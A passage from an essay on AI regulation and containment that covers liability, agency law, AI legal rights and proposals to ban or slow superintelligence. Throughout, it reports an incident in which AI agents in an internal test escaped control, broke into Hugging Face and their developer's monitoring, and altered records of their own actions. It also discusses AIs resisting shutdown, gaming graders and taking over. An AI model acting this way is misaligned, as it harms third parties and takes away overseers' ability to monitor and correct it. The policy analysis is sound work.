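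The European rules have a similar gap. They apply to models on the European market, and the Act's recitals exclude a model that a company uses only for internal processes, provided these aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. For a released model, the code of practice allows five days to report a serious cyberattack. Reporting deadlines generally start when a company learns what its model has done. OpenAI took 23 days from the first alert to find out and announced its responsibility one day later, so the five-day deadline would have changed little. A duty to monitor internal tests would have been more useful than a shorter deadline.

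*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, wants it to cover models during training and evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI defines an incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This definition might not cover an agent that escaped and vandalised a public website. It might not cover one that broke into its own developer's monitoring system either, although OpenAI also proposed stronger protection for developers' internal controls.

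*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose agents were responsible. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has since announced an investigation. Members of Congress asked OpenAI for key records and got little. *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the European AI Board, which brings together the member states' regulators, put recent AI incidents on the agenda for its 17 September meeting.

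The most detailed public account came from METR and Redwood Research, which could write it only because OpenAI gave them access. According to Mission Local, the company limited them to an 18-day period, although it had noticed irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to investigate how well its safeguards had worked or how it had responded. An inspector with legal powers wouldn't have had to accept those terms.

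Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. It would have required yearly outside audits and a "kill switch", a means of shutting a model down completely. The kill switch would probably not have helped, because OpenAI could already stop its test. An audit might have helped a great deal if the auditor had asked in June what monitoring covered internal tests. None of the newer state bills that CSIS examined includes a kill switch. Illinois has kept the audit, but its auditors will check a company against the safety framework that the company wrote, so a developer that promises little can pass easily.

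### Washington and Beijing

President Trump's administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI development. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws but dropped it. That December the president signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states with "onerous" AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, argues that no president or agency can erase state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). An executive order can't repeal them by itself, so this one relies on lawsuits and funding.

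Congress can override state law, and in June two members of the House, a Republican and a Democrat, published a draft that would do so for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft does too little about the dangers of advanced AI. But according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), it would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, which is more than California or New York requires. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A three-year freeze would be a serious drawback, because states have already found a gap in a law less than a year old. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks November's elections won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring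 a federal standard and tougher oversight.

The administration has also become more worried about the most capable models. CSIS traces this to April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. The White House considered requiring a government review before release, but settled in June for a voluntary scheme. Five leading developers now have agreements that let a federal centre test their models before release. Safety testing remains voluntary, but on 12 June the government, seeing a threat from foreign users, issued a binding order under export controls that blocked non-US citizens from using two of Anthropic's models.

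China relies more on approval before release. Under interim measures from 2023, a company must pass a security assessment before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The measures exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China, so they too do not cover a model that stays inside a company. In November 2026 China announced that it would set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. If the standards cover training and internal testing, they will address Korzekwa's objection that danger begins before release. Their effect will depend largely on how strict they are and who checks compliance.

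### What the law can reach

Since a statute can't act on a model's weights, it has to work through people and organisations that can pay fines, lose contracts or go to prison, and through the things they need in order to build AI. The most useful of these is probably computing hardware. Suppose a specialised chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. To reach the states' threshold of 10^26 operations, a developer would need 100,000 such chips for

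10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds

or about 29 days. A project of that size needs a large building, a great deal of electricity and chips from a handful of suppliers. A government that wants to know who is training frontier models can find out.

Governments can also require records and send inspectors. The European Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, test the model itself and, if the risks are serious enough, order the company to withdraw it from the market. Illinois forbids large developers to develop or operate a frontier model unless they have filed a current disclosure statement with the state. With powers like these, regulators can ask what a company has tested, what it found and what it did about it each time the model changes, without having to predict what the model will learn.

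Copying a model is far easier than training one. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file, which fits on a portable hard drive. Neither the developer nor a regulator can recall every copy. Wiener, who favours regulation, told Mission Local that "the genie is out of the bottle" because anyone can download a great many open models, many of them from abroad.

Regulators have some power over foreign developers. The AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based, and the state laws cover models that operate even partly within the state. These rules work well against a company that has customers, staff or bank accounts to lose, but badly against one that posts its weights online and earns nothing in the country. In that case, the regulator has to turn to the local businesses that use the model, which are subject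 to its rules but probably know much less about how the developer trained it.

The most important limit on regulating a learning system is that a rule can require a test for a known danger, such as help with making a pathogen, but not for a danger that nobody has thought of. It can require companies to look for surprises and report them, which is why the exclusion of near misses is such a serious flaw. A model's size is also a poor measure of what it can do. Critics of SB 1047 feared that a fixed computing threshold would eventually cover routine models while missing smaller ones that reach dangerous abilities through more efficient training (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The European Commission's power to designate models below its threshold is a reasonable answer to this. California requires its Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions every year, but they take effect only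 if the legislature acts.

### Do the rules do more harm than good?

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. She dismisses the 2026 amendments as mostly cosmetic because they postponed the problem without fixing it. Her complaint is strongest for small firms. A company with ten employees that sells hiring software must keep technical records, manage risks and arrange human oversight, and until the standards appear it can't be sure what will satisfy a regulator. It may decide not to sell in Europe, and employers there may keep using older methods that are no fairer.

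The same argument is much weaker against the state laws, because few companies train models that large and earn $500 million a year. Developers on this scale already write most of the required documents. CSIS finds that the bills that became law were the ones that mirrored existing industry practice, which keeps the cost low but limits how much the laws can change what developers do.

The other complaint is that rules produce paperwork and false confidence. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it focused on only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security". The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that quarterly risk summaries could become a formality, filed even when nothing has changed, and bury the information that matters. This could easily happen, and nobody outside the state government can tell whether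 it already has. It would be better to require a report when a company gives its agents new permissions, trains a much more capable model or finds that a model has got past a control. If none of these happened in a quarter, the company would need to file a line at most.

In August 2024, eight members of Congress from California urged Newsom to reject SB 1047, calling the dangers it addressed "hypothetical". Two of them, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local after the attack on Hugging Face that they didn't regret their opposition, and Khanna said regulation belongs at the federal level. A single national rule would be simpler for companies and reach developers outside California. But Congress hasn't passed one, and its members depend on the records that OpenAI is willing to share.

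## Could the law govern an AI as it governs people and companies?

The methods used to govern people and companies might also work on AI agents, and they don't require anyone to prove in advance what an agent will do. An accountant, for example, keeps learning and changing, so Harari's argument about machines applies to her too. She makes decisions that nobody foresaw and may be able to move all her employer's money. Her employer can't guarantee that she will never steal, but it pays her to do good work, has an auditor check the books and can dismiss her, and a court can fine or imprison her. Companies also act in ways that no lawmaker planned, and governments keep most of them in order with inspections, lawsuits and the power to close them down.

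### The responsibility gap

These methods need somebody to hold responsible. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that when a learning machine causes harm, there may be nobody to hold responsible. He considered it fair to hold a person responsible only if she had enough control, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could have chosen to act differently. With an ordinary product, the instructions determine who had control. Someone who burns down her house with a candle is responsible because everyone knows candles can start fires, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because no user expects that.

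Matthias then imagined a lift that keeps adapting to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can say that it chose a suitable learning program and couldn't have known what the lift would learn there. The mistake isn't even a defect, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias didn't think society would give up such machines, so he expected more and more cases in which it would be unjust to blame anyone.

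His lift keeps learning while in use, unlike the models inside most AI agents. But developers can't foresee everything even a fixed model will do, so the gap exists even when a model stops learning at release.

The argument is weaker when it infers that the manufacturer is blameless because the error was unpredictable. The manufacturer couldn't know that the lift would strand this executive on this day, but it knew that such lifts sometimes strand people, and sold them anyway. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for failing to warn buyers. He also says it is no use knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance, because that doesn't guarantee that a particular lift won't fail. He may be right about blame, but a court can order someone to pay without blaming them, and statistics are very useful for deciding that.

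### Who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing?

A café owner tells her AI agent to keep the storeroom stocked as cheaply as possible. One night it finds a bargain on industrial drain cleaner and orders 200 litres, which a courier leaves in the storeroom. The containers mustn't get hot, but the storeroom is next to the ovens. Before anyone has looked at the delivery, a container bursts, and the liquid runs through the floor and ruins £20,000 worth of cloth in the tailor's shop below. The seller had labelled everything correctly. Neither the café owner nor the agent's developer had expected it to buy industrial chemicals.

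| Rule | What the tailor has to show | Who pays the £20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for carelessness | The owner or the developer didn't take reasonable care, and harm of this kind was foreseeable | Whoever was careless, or the tailor himself if nobody was |
| An employer's liability for employees, extended to AI agents | The agent was doing its job, and a human buyer who did the same would have been careless | The café owner, even if she supervised the agent well |
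| Strict liability for the developer | The agent's purchase caused the damage | The developer, however careful it was |
| Strict liability for the user, with compulsory insurance | The agent's purchase caused the damage | The café owner's insurer, and through it everyone who pays premiums |

Matthias's gap appears only in the first row. Strict liability, which makes people pay for harm however careful they were, closes the gap as far as money is concerned. So does an employer's liability, provided courts are willing to ask whether a machine behaved as a careful person would have.

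Insurers use the statistics that Matthias set aside. If 100,000 businesses insure their purchasing agents and 50 agents a year cause damage averaging £20,000 each, claims come to £1 million a year, or £10 per business. The insurer doesn't need to know which agent will buy drain cleaner. If it finds that claims halve when a person has to approve unusual orders, it can take £5 off the premium of every café that switches approval on. Matthias mentions insurance and taxation as ways to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault, such as a Mars rover falling into a hole during a sandstorm.

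Strict liability has drawbacks too. A developer can't see what is next to a customer's storeroom, so if it has to pay for every accident, it will charge careful customers for accidents caused by careless ones. More seriously, nobody can pay more than they have. If a company worth $10 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $10 billion. But the company can lose only the $10 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss is $100 million. It has little financial reason to spend more than that on prevention, although prevention is worth a hundred times as much to everyone else.

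One remedy is to charge companies more for smaller accidents. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, cite a proposal by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil to combine strict liability for advanced AI with punitive damages, which exceed the harm done. A court could use such damages to make a company pay for the catastrophe it risked as well as for the accident that revealed the risk. That would attach a financial penalty to near misses like the break-in at Hugging Face, which California's reporting law left out.

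### Agency law without a legal agent

The café owner's legal position would have been clear if she had employed a human buyer. Agency law covers people, such as brokers and employees, who act on behalf of someone else (the principal). It is hard to apply to machines. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a founder who staffs a start-up with AI agents instead of people. The agents may do things that would be crimes or civil wrongs if a person did them, but they aren't legal persons, and it may be hard to hold the founder liable for what they did on their own.

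*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) therefore uses agency law as a guide for new rules. In the standard summary of American law, a principal is liable for an agent's wrong if it fell within the authority she gave, if she approved it afterwards, or if she was careless in choosing, training or supervising the agent. Kolt thinks a similar rule could cover the firms that design, deploy and supervise AI agents. The café owner might then owe the tailor compensation for letting software buy anything from anyone, and the developer might owe it for selling a purchasing agent it had never tested on hazardous goods.

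American law limits this duty to foreseeable harm, which raises Matthias's problem again. Kolt doubts that the limit suits machines whose behaviour is hard to predict. He also quotes a warning from the philosopher Matthew Oliver that the rules could reward neglect. A principal's liability depends partly on how much control she has, so a café owner who never looks at her agent's orders could face less liability than one who checks them.

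Kolt would assign responsibility by asking who could have prevented the harm and who has the money to put it right. In the café's case, that is mostly the developer, which could make every customer's agent ask before buying anything hazardous. If the owner had switched that check off, the responsibility would be mostly hers. I expect many court cases to involve arguments about who switched off what, so the agent's settings need to be on record.

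Employers also control employees by paying them, watching them and threatening to punish them. Kolt thinks all three work badly on AI agents. A bonus has no effect on software that doesn't value money. Developers could make an agent value its own money, but it would then have a reason to put its interests ahead of its user's, which is the problem agency law exists to solve. He adds that AI agents often fail through incompetence, which a bonus can't fix.

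The agents that attacked Hugging Face don't fit that last point well. They were highly competent, and OpenAI's training had probably encouraged what they did. An AI agent's closest equivalent to a salary is the reward it gets in training, which is set by the developer, not the business that later uses the agent.

### Agents that refuse illegal orders

If threats don't work on an agent, developers could try to build in respect for the law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to refuse illegal actions, even when those actions would benefit the people they work for.

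Suppose the café owner tells her AI agent to leave cash sales out of the tax return. A human bookkeeper would have a good reason to refuse, because she could be prosecuted herself. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), an analysis of the proposal, explains that agency law developed on the assumption that agents have their own duty to obey the law. That duty helps stop principals from profiting by having others do wrong for them. An AI agent has no such duty, so replacing the bookkeeper with an obedient one removes a check on the owner.

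The same check matters much more in government. An official who wants to arrest his opponents illegally needs many people to help him, and some of them will refuse. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that before governments give AI agents official power, they should verify that the agents will obey the law even when told to break it.

A law-following agent's refusals are a built-in safeguard and can weaken like any other. The agent also has to know what is illegal, which even judges sometimes dispute. If it refuses whenever it has some doubt, businesses can't use it for ordinary work, but if it refuses only obvious crimes, it will help with many less obvious ones.

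Obeying the law may also not be enough. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when people do them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. One diner who books three restaurants and cancels two is a nuisance, but a million agents doing this every evening could ruin restaurants without breaking any law. Many laws also depend on intent, which is hard to apply to a machine. Breaking into a computer, for example, is usually a crime only if someone intended to do it, and apparently nobody at OpenAI intended to break into Hugging Face.

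To enforce a requirement that AI agents follow the law, a regulator would need to test them before deployment by giving them tempting illegal orders, and test them again after they had been working for a while. It would also need a way to trace an agent to a responsible person, and records that the agent can't alter. Kolt draws on proposals for agent identifiers, live monitoring and activity logs. An identifier would work rather like a number plate, and could have greatly shortened the five days between Hugging Face's announcement of the break-in and OpenAI's public admission.

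But some of those agents altered the records of their own actions, and an agent like that might also remove its number plate. Websites and banks would therefore have to turn away agents that don't carry one. The law would have to penalize people who strip the training out of downloaded models, since the models can't be fined. O'Keefe and colleagues call their proposal a first step that leaves many important questions unanswered.

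### Should an AI be able to own property and sue?

A more radical option is to give the AI itself something to lose by making it a legal person. A legal person is anything the law treats as having its own rights and duties, such as the right to own property or go to court. Companies, some rivers in New Zealand and some gods in India are legal persons. In Digital Watch's transcript of his Davos speech, Harari says their personhood has always been a fiction, because human executives or trustees made the decisions. An AI could soon manage a bank account, file a lawsuit and run a company with no human involved.

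Harari warned leaders that they might not get to decide for themselves whether to recognise AIs as legal persons. If the United States recognised millions of them, these AIs could start companies and invent financial products too complex for people to understand or regulate. Other countries would have to let the companies in or cut themselves off from the American financial system. He said that in ten years it would be too late to choose, and that it was already too late on social media, where AI bots had behaved like persons for a decade.

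Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, think giving AIs some rights would make people safer. They consider future AIs whose goals conflict with ours and that can plan strategically and do serious harm, but would not be sure to win a fight. They describe the situation as a game in which people can "attack" by, for example, shutting the AI down or retraining it, and the AI can attack by permanently disempowering people.

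| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **The AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

People and the AI each do better by attacking, whatever the other side does, so both attack and get 1,000 each when they could have had 3,000 each. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down. A contract not to fight doesn't help either, because if the AI broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it.

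Courts can enforce small contracts, though. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. Salib and Goldstein would therefore let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for certain wrongs. Each trade leaves both sides better off and adds to the value of peace. In this game, once future trade is worth more than 2,000 to the AI, it does better to leave peaceful people alone than to attack them. It would still do better to attack people who were about to attack it, so peace also depends on trust.

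Once an AI has property, a court can take some of it away. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve their own abilities without human oversight, and might require them to record how they use computing power. They would base penalties on how much an offence helped the AI escape control, since the offence may not have done any damage yet. They would not give AIs a right to copy themselves or a general right to privacy.

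Yoshua Bengio told the Guardian that he opposes AI rights because they "would mean we're not allowed to shut them down". *Thanks to Rights-Balancing, We Don't Need to Choose Between AI Rights* replies that human rights law has always balanced one group's rights against another's. That is true, but courts take months to balance rights, and people may need to stop a dangerous agent within minutes. Salib and Goldstein's plan also seems to need some limit on shutdown, because property is worth little to an AI whose owner can delete it tomorrow. The gains from trade build up over years, but developers replace their models every few months.

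The case for giving an AI legal rights depends largely on whether it already has goals of its own. Kolt warns that designing agents to value their own money or freedom could create conflicts of interest and give them a reason to resist shutdown. Salib and Goldstein assume the conflict already exists and want to make it less dangerous. Today's agents mostly cause trouble while pursuing tasks people gave them, so for now giving them rights would create the risks Kolt describes and bring little benefit.

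Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI might use its property to become so powerful that it no longer needed to trade. They answer that an AI without rights would attack anyway, so in the worst case rights only delay the conflict, though people might then face a stronger opponent. This answer depends on their assumption that conflict is almost certain without rights, which is the most doubtful part of their model.

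### How far the comparison holds

Punishment deters people because they have something to lose, can't escape it by copying themselves, and are weaker than the state. AI agents in late 2026 don't meet the first condition because they own nothing, and a fine for something an agent did would fall on its user or developer. A company can't feel a fine either, but its managers and shareholders can, and they can change what the company does. The law can govern AI agents in the same indirect way as long as there are people behind them with money and liberty to lose.

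Developers can also retrain a model, which no court can do to a person. If that works, it corrects every copy the developer runs. But if the model has learned to please its grader, retraining may only teach it to look better in tests.

The second condition holds for only some agents. An agent that reaches a commercial model over the internet can't copy the model's weights, but one that runs on an organisation's own computers may be able to. Deleting a single copy is not a punishment, and it prevents little. For example, switching off one of the agents that attacked Hugging Face would have left hundreds of others running.

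The third condition still holds. Agents can break into companies' computer systems, but they run in data centres that need electricity, staff and paying customers, and the police can enter those buildings.

If an agent could earn money and rent its own servers, with no owner behind it, there would be nobody to hold strictly liable. Governments would have to act on the companies that rent out servers and hold bank accounts, as they do when criminals use false names. If copies of the agent spread beyond those companies' reach, retraining the original would no longer correct them. And if AI systems became stronger than the state, nobody could enforce a court's ruling against them. Salib and Goldstein's bargain would fail at about the same point, since an AI that could easily defeat people would have much less reason to trade with them.

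## What do those who do not trust containment propose instead?

Courts, inspectors and off switches can control AI systems only while people are more powerful than those systems. Some writers and developers expect people to lose that advantage, or think the chance of losing it is too high to accept, so they want to act earlier or in some other way. Most of their proposals still need monitoring, law or technical limits.

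| Proposal | What it would change | What it assumes | What it would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban superintelligence | Whether anyone builds it | Inspectors can find secret projects | A treaty, chip tracking, inspections |
| Slow down | How much time safety work gets | The time is long enough, and rivals slow down too | Law, outside evaluators |
| Build a predictor without goals | What kind of system developers make | Nobody turns it into an agent | Control over who uses it and how |
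| Instil care for people | What the system wants | Later learning leaves the motive alone | Repeated testing |
| Make society resilient | How much harm a failure does | People can recover from the failure | Incident reports, ordinary security |
| Build human trust first | Whether rivals cooperate | Trust can grow as fast as AI does | Some way to check promises |

### Don't build it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence made with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. Training shapes a model's behaviour only indirectly, so they think nobody can choose what goals such a machine will have. They also think people couldn't learn from the first failure, because nobody would survive it.

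Someone who doubts that superintelligence would cause human extinction can still support a ban on building it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a 10% chance of extinction, roughly what many experts expect, is reason enough. The nuclear industry takes strict precautions against far less likely accidents.

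In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. The ban would last until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it "safely and controllably". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Harari among the first signatories, along with the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon. The AI Safety Newsletter later counted more than 50,000 signatories.

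The institute also published a poll in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Its president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% don't want a race to build it. The poll doesn't establish that, because it found only that 5% support unregulated development, and someone who wants regulation may still want their country to build it first.

Russell says the statement isn't a ban in the usual sense, because it only asks for adequate safety measures. It is hard to apply because it forbids a result, and nobody knows in advance which training run would produce it. Scher and colleagues, who work at Yudkowsky's institute, therefore drafted a treaty that forbids things inspectors can measure. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit any training run above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the size at which the American state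 laws begin to apply. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s (a leading chip of 2023) or their equivalent outside a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Suppose someone hides 16 of these chips in a warehouse, and each does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Reaching the upper limit would take

10^24 ÷ (16 × 4 × 10^14) = 1.6 × 10^8 seconds

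or about five years. That looks safe, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years, the warehouse could produce an equally capable model in 67 days. Inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller groups of chips, and eventually for ordinary home computers.

The treaty therefore also bans research that would make general AI models more capable or make the treaty harder to verify. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. It is also harder to police than training, because research can produce new ideas without a data centre. They would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, and monitoring should be easier because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Missing even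 one discovery could have serious consequences, since the transformer, the design behind today's language models, gave about two years' worth of ordinary progress on its own.

The draft also assumes that governments act before AI can do much of the research itself, which has become less plausible. METR now attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. If AI can already do much of the research, governments would have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones. Scher and colleagues say that would be more invasive.

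Supporters of a halt accept that no government is ready to sign an agreement. They also accept that a halt would give up real benefits and could create openings for authoritarian abuse, but they think the present race is worse because it could leave ten people or fewer in control of superintelligence.

Dario Amodei calls stopping "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. This is a strong objection to the United States stopping alone, since Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. It is weaker against a treaty that also binds China, but such a treaty would depend on inspectors finding any secret project in time, which nobody has tried to do.

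### Slow it down

Many people inside the AI companies want something between a race and a ban. In July, 1,386 employees of leading developers signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development, because the world lacks them, but they don't yet ask anyone to slow down. Fortune (2026) called the letter's language careful and slightly vague.

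The signatories say every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would be better off if both held back, but either loses by holding back alone.

By September, Amodei was asking for the slowdown itself in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He says that pausing made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks today's models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He changed his mind because of the attack on Hugging Face and because AI had begun to speed up its own development. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group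 of agents with similar motives could take over the entire internet.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law that would require companies to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test these models, and evaluators with roughly an employee's access would work inside each company. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. These rules would close the gap that the Hugging Face attack revealed in California's law, which barely covered internal tests.

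Another rule would limit how fast AI can improve AI. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to help build the next one.

Anthropic has begun to apply some of this to itself. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It has also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on future ones.

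Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate how much a wait after every new AI model would delay superintelligence. They used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group that studies how AI might develop. In that forecast, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

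Suppose that building the next model takes 360 units of research, and that researchers complete two units a day with the old model or three with the new one. If they use the new model immediately, they finish in 120 days. If they wait 60 days before using it, they complete 120 units with the old model and the other 240 in 80 days with the new one, so they finish in 140 days, 20 days later than without the wait.

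If the new model let them complete 12 units a day, they would finish in 30 days without the wait and in 80 with it. The rule therefore slows a company most when a new model is much better than the last one, which is also when outsiders most need time to examine it. It slows steady progress much less.

Four months is well short of the year or two that Amodei hoped for, although his plan would let an agency lengthen the wait. The six-week training delay has an even smaller effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic delayed training mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Those improvements would be worth having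 even if the forecast date didn't move, but they don't slow the field.

Some critics think even a much longer wait would be the wrong remedy. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had earlier described Amodei's plan as slowing to 50 km/h, but changed the figure to 85 after reading about the 14 days. He thinks the driver should stop, because nobody knows where the edge is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months, and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

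Lifland would also pause now and try hard to negotiate a deal with China. He would resume only if the talks failed, and then as slowly as possible. He and Amodei disagree mainly about how long alignment will take. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small without a pause. Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China.

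*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that big companies can afford but their smaller competitors can't. He is right about the economics, because a company with one family of models can spread the cost of audits over billions of dollars in sales, while a firm that adapts fifty small models for fifty clients would have to pay for audits repeatedly.

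Congress could exempt small firms, as the state laws mostly do, though safety advocates also worry about small downloadable models. Sacks's accusation is a good reason not to let Anthropic draft the details, but it isn't evidence that testing and waiting periods don't work.

Sacks told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that fears about AI were "becoming a panic". According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, he would rely on product liability and have no approval regime. Amodei wants both, and says in a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that following the new rules shouldn't protect a company from being sued. Amodei's position seems better, since liability does little to prevent damage too large for a company to pay for.

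VandeHei and Allen note that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed nothing. The leading developers had signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

### Build a predictor that wants nothing

Yoshua Bengio thinks it is a mistake to build agents at all. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a system called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict but pursue no goals. One part would produce theories to explain the evidence, and another would use those theories to answer questions and attach a probability to each answer. If asked about a new drug, the system would estimate the chance of a dangerous side effect without aiming to influence whether anyone took the drug.

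Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea. It began with about $30 million from donors, which is less than developers spend to train one leading model.

Scientist AI could help researchers directly and could also screen the actions of ordinary agents. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause some specified harm, and a simple program would block the action if the probability was too high. This is similar to the shield on the water tank, except that it relies on an estimate instead of a proof. It could therefore cover situations that nobody can model exactly, but offer only risk-limited containment.

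Even a very accurate guard might block too many harmless actions. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, one of which is harmful, and the guard judges 99% of actions correctly. It will probably catch the harmful one, but it will also block about 100 harmless ones. An employee who reviews the blocked actions will find that nearly all of them were fine, and may soon start approving them without looking. LawZero would need to show that its guard raises few false alarms and catches actions that the agent's own safeguards miss.

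The most serious objection is that anyone can turn a good predictor into an agent. They could ask it which command is most likely to finish a job, run that command, report the result and ask again. The scaffolding around today's agents works much the same way. Businesses generally want a job done more than they want it explained, so somebody will be tempted to build such an agent.

Bengio's approach could still make the predictor itself less dangerous, since it would have no goals of its own to distort its answers. But keeping it from becoming part of an agent would take secure weights, limits on what users can ask it and connect it to, and probably a law against removing those limits.

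A predictor could also do harm without any loop. If its forecast that a bank was about to fail were published, customers might withdraw their money and make the forecast come true. A system rewarded for accuracy could learn to favour such self-fulfilling forecasts. To prevent this, developers would have to train it on questions whose answers its forecasts can't affect, such as those about past events.

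### Make it care about people

Hinton would accept a powerful agent but change its goals. He suggests that developers give AI something like maternal instincts, which would work only if the instincts last. In Las Vegas, he argued that they probably would, because most of these caring AI mothers wouldn't want us to die and so wouldn't want to get rid of the instinct.

This is a reasonable answer to the fear that an AI would deliberately rewrite its own motives. But most of the changes researchers have measured in today's systems were not deliberate. Shao and colleagues' coding agent, for example, became less safe just by saving notes on software repairs. An AI could want to keep caring about people and still gradually lose that motive through its work.

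Hinton's answer also makes the AI harder to correct, because an agent that protects its motives from change will protect mistaken ones too. Suppose training produces an AI that cares a great deal about people's safety and too little about their freedom. When developers try to fix this, the AI may see them much as a mother sees a toddler who wants to play in the road. Getting the AI's care right the first time therefore becomes more important as developers make that care harder to change.

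They would also struggle to tell whether they had, because a model that only wants to please its grader can pass the same tests.

OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman doubt that good motives would be enough. In a memo quoted by VandeHei and Allen, they warn that an AI vastly beyond our understanding "may also be beyond our control", even if it is perfectly aligned. They want shared limits on how far AI may outstrip human intelligence, and want developers to prove their safeguards work before each new step. Unlike Hinton, who plans for people to live well after losing control, they aim to keep it.

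### Prepare society for failures

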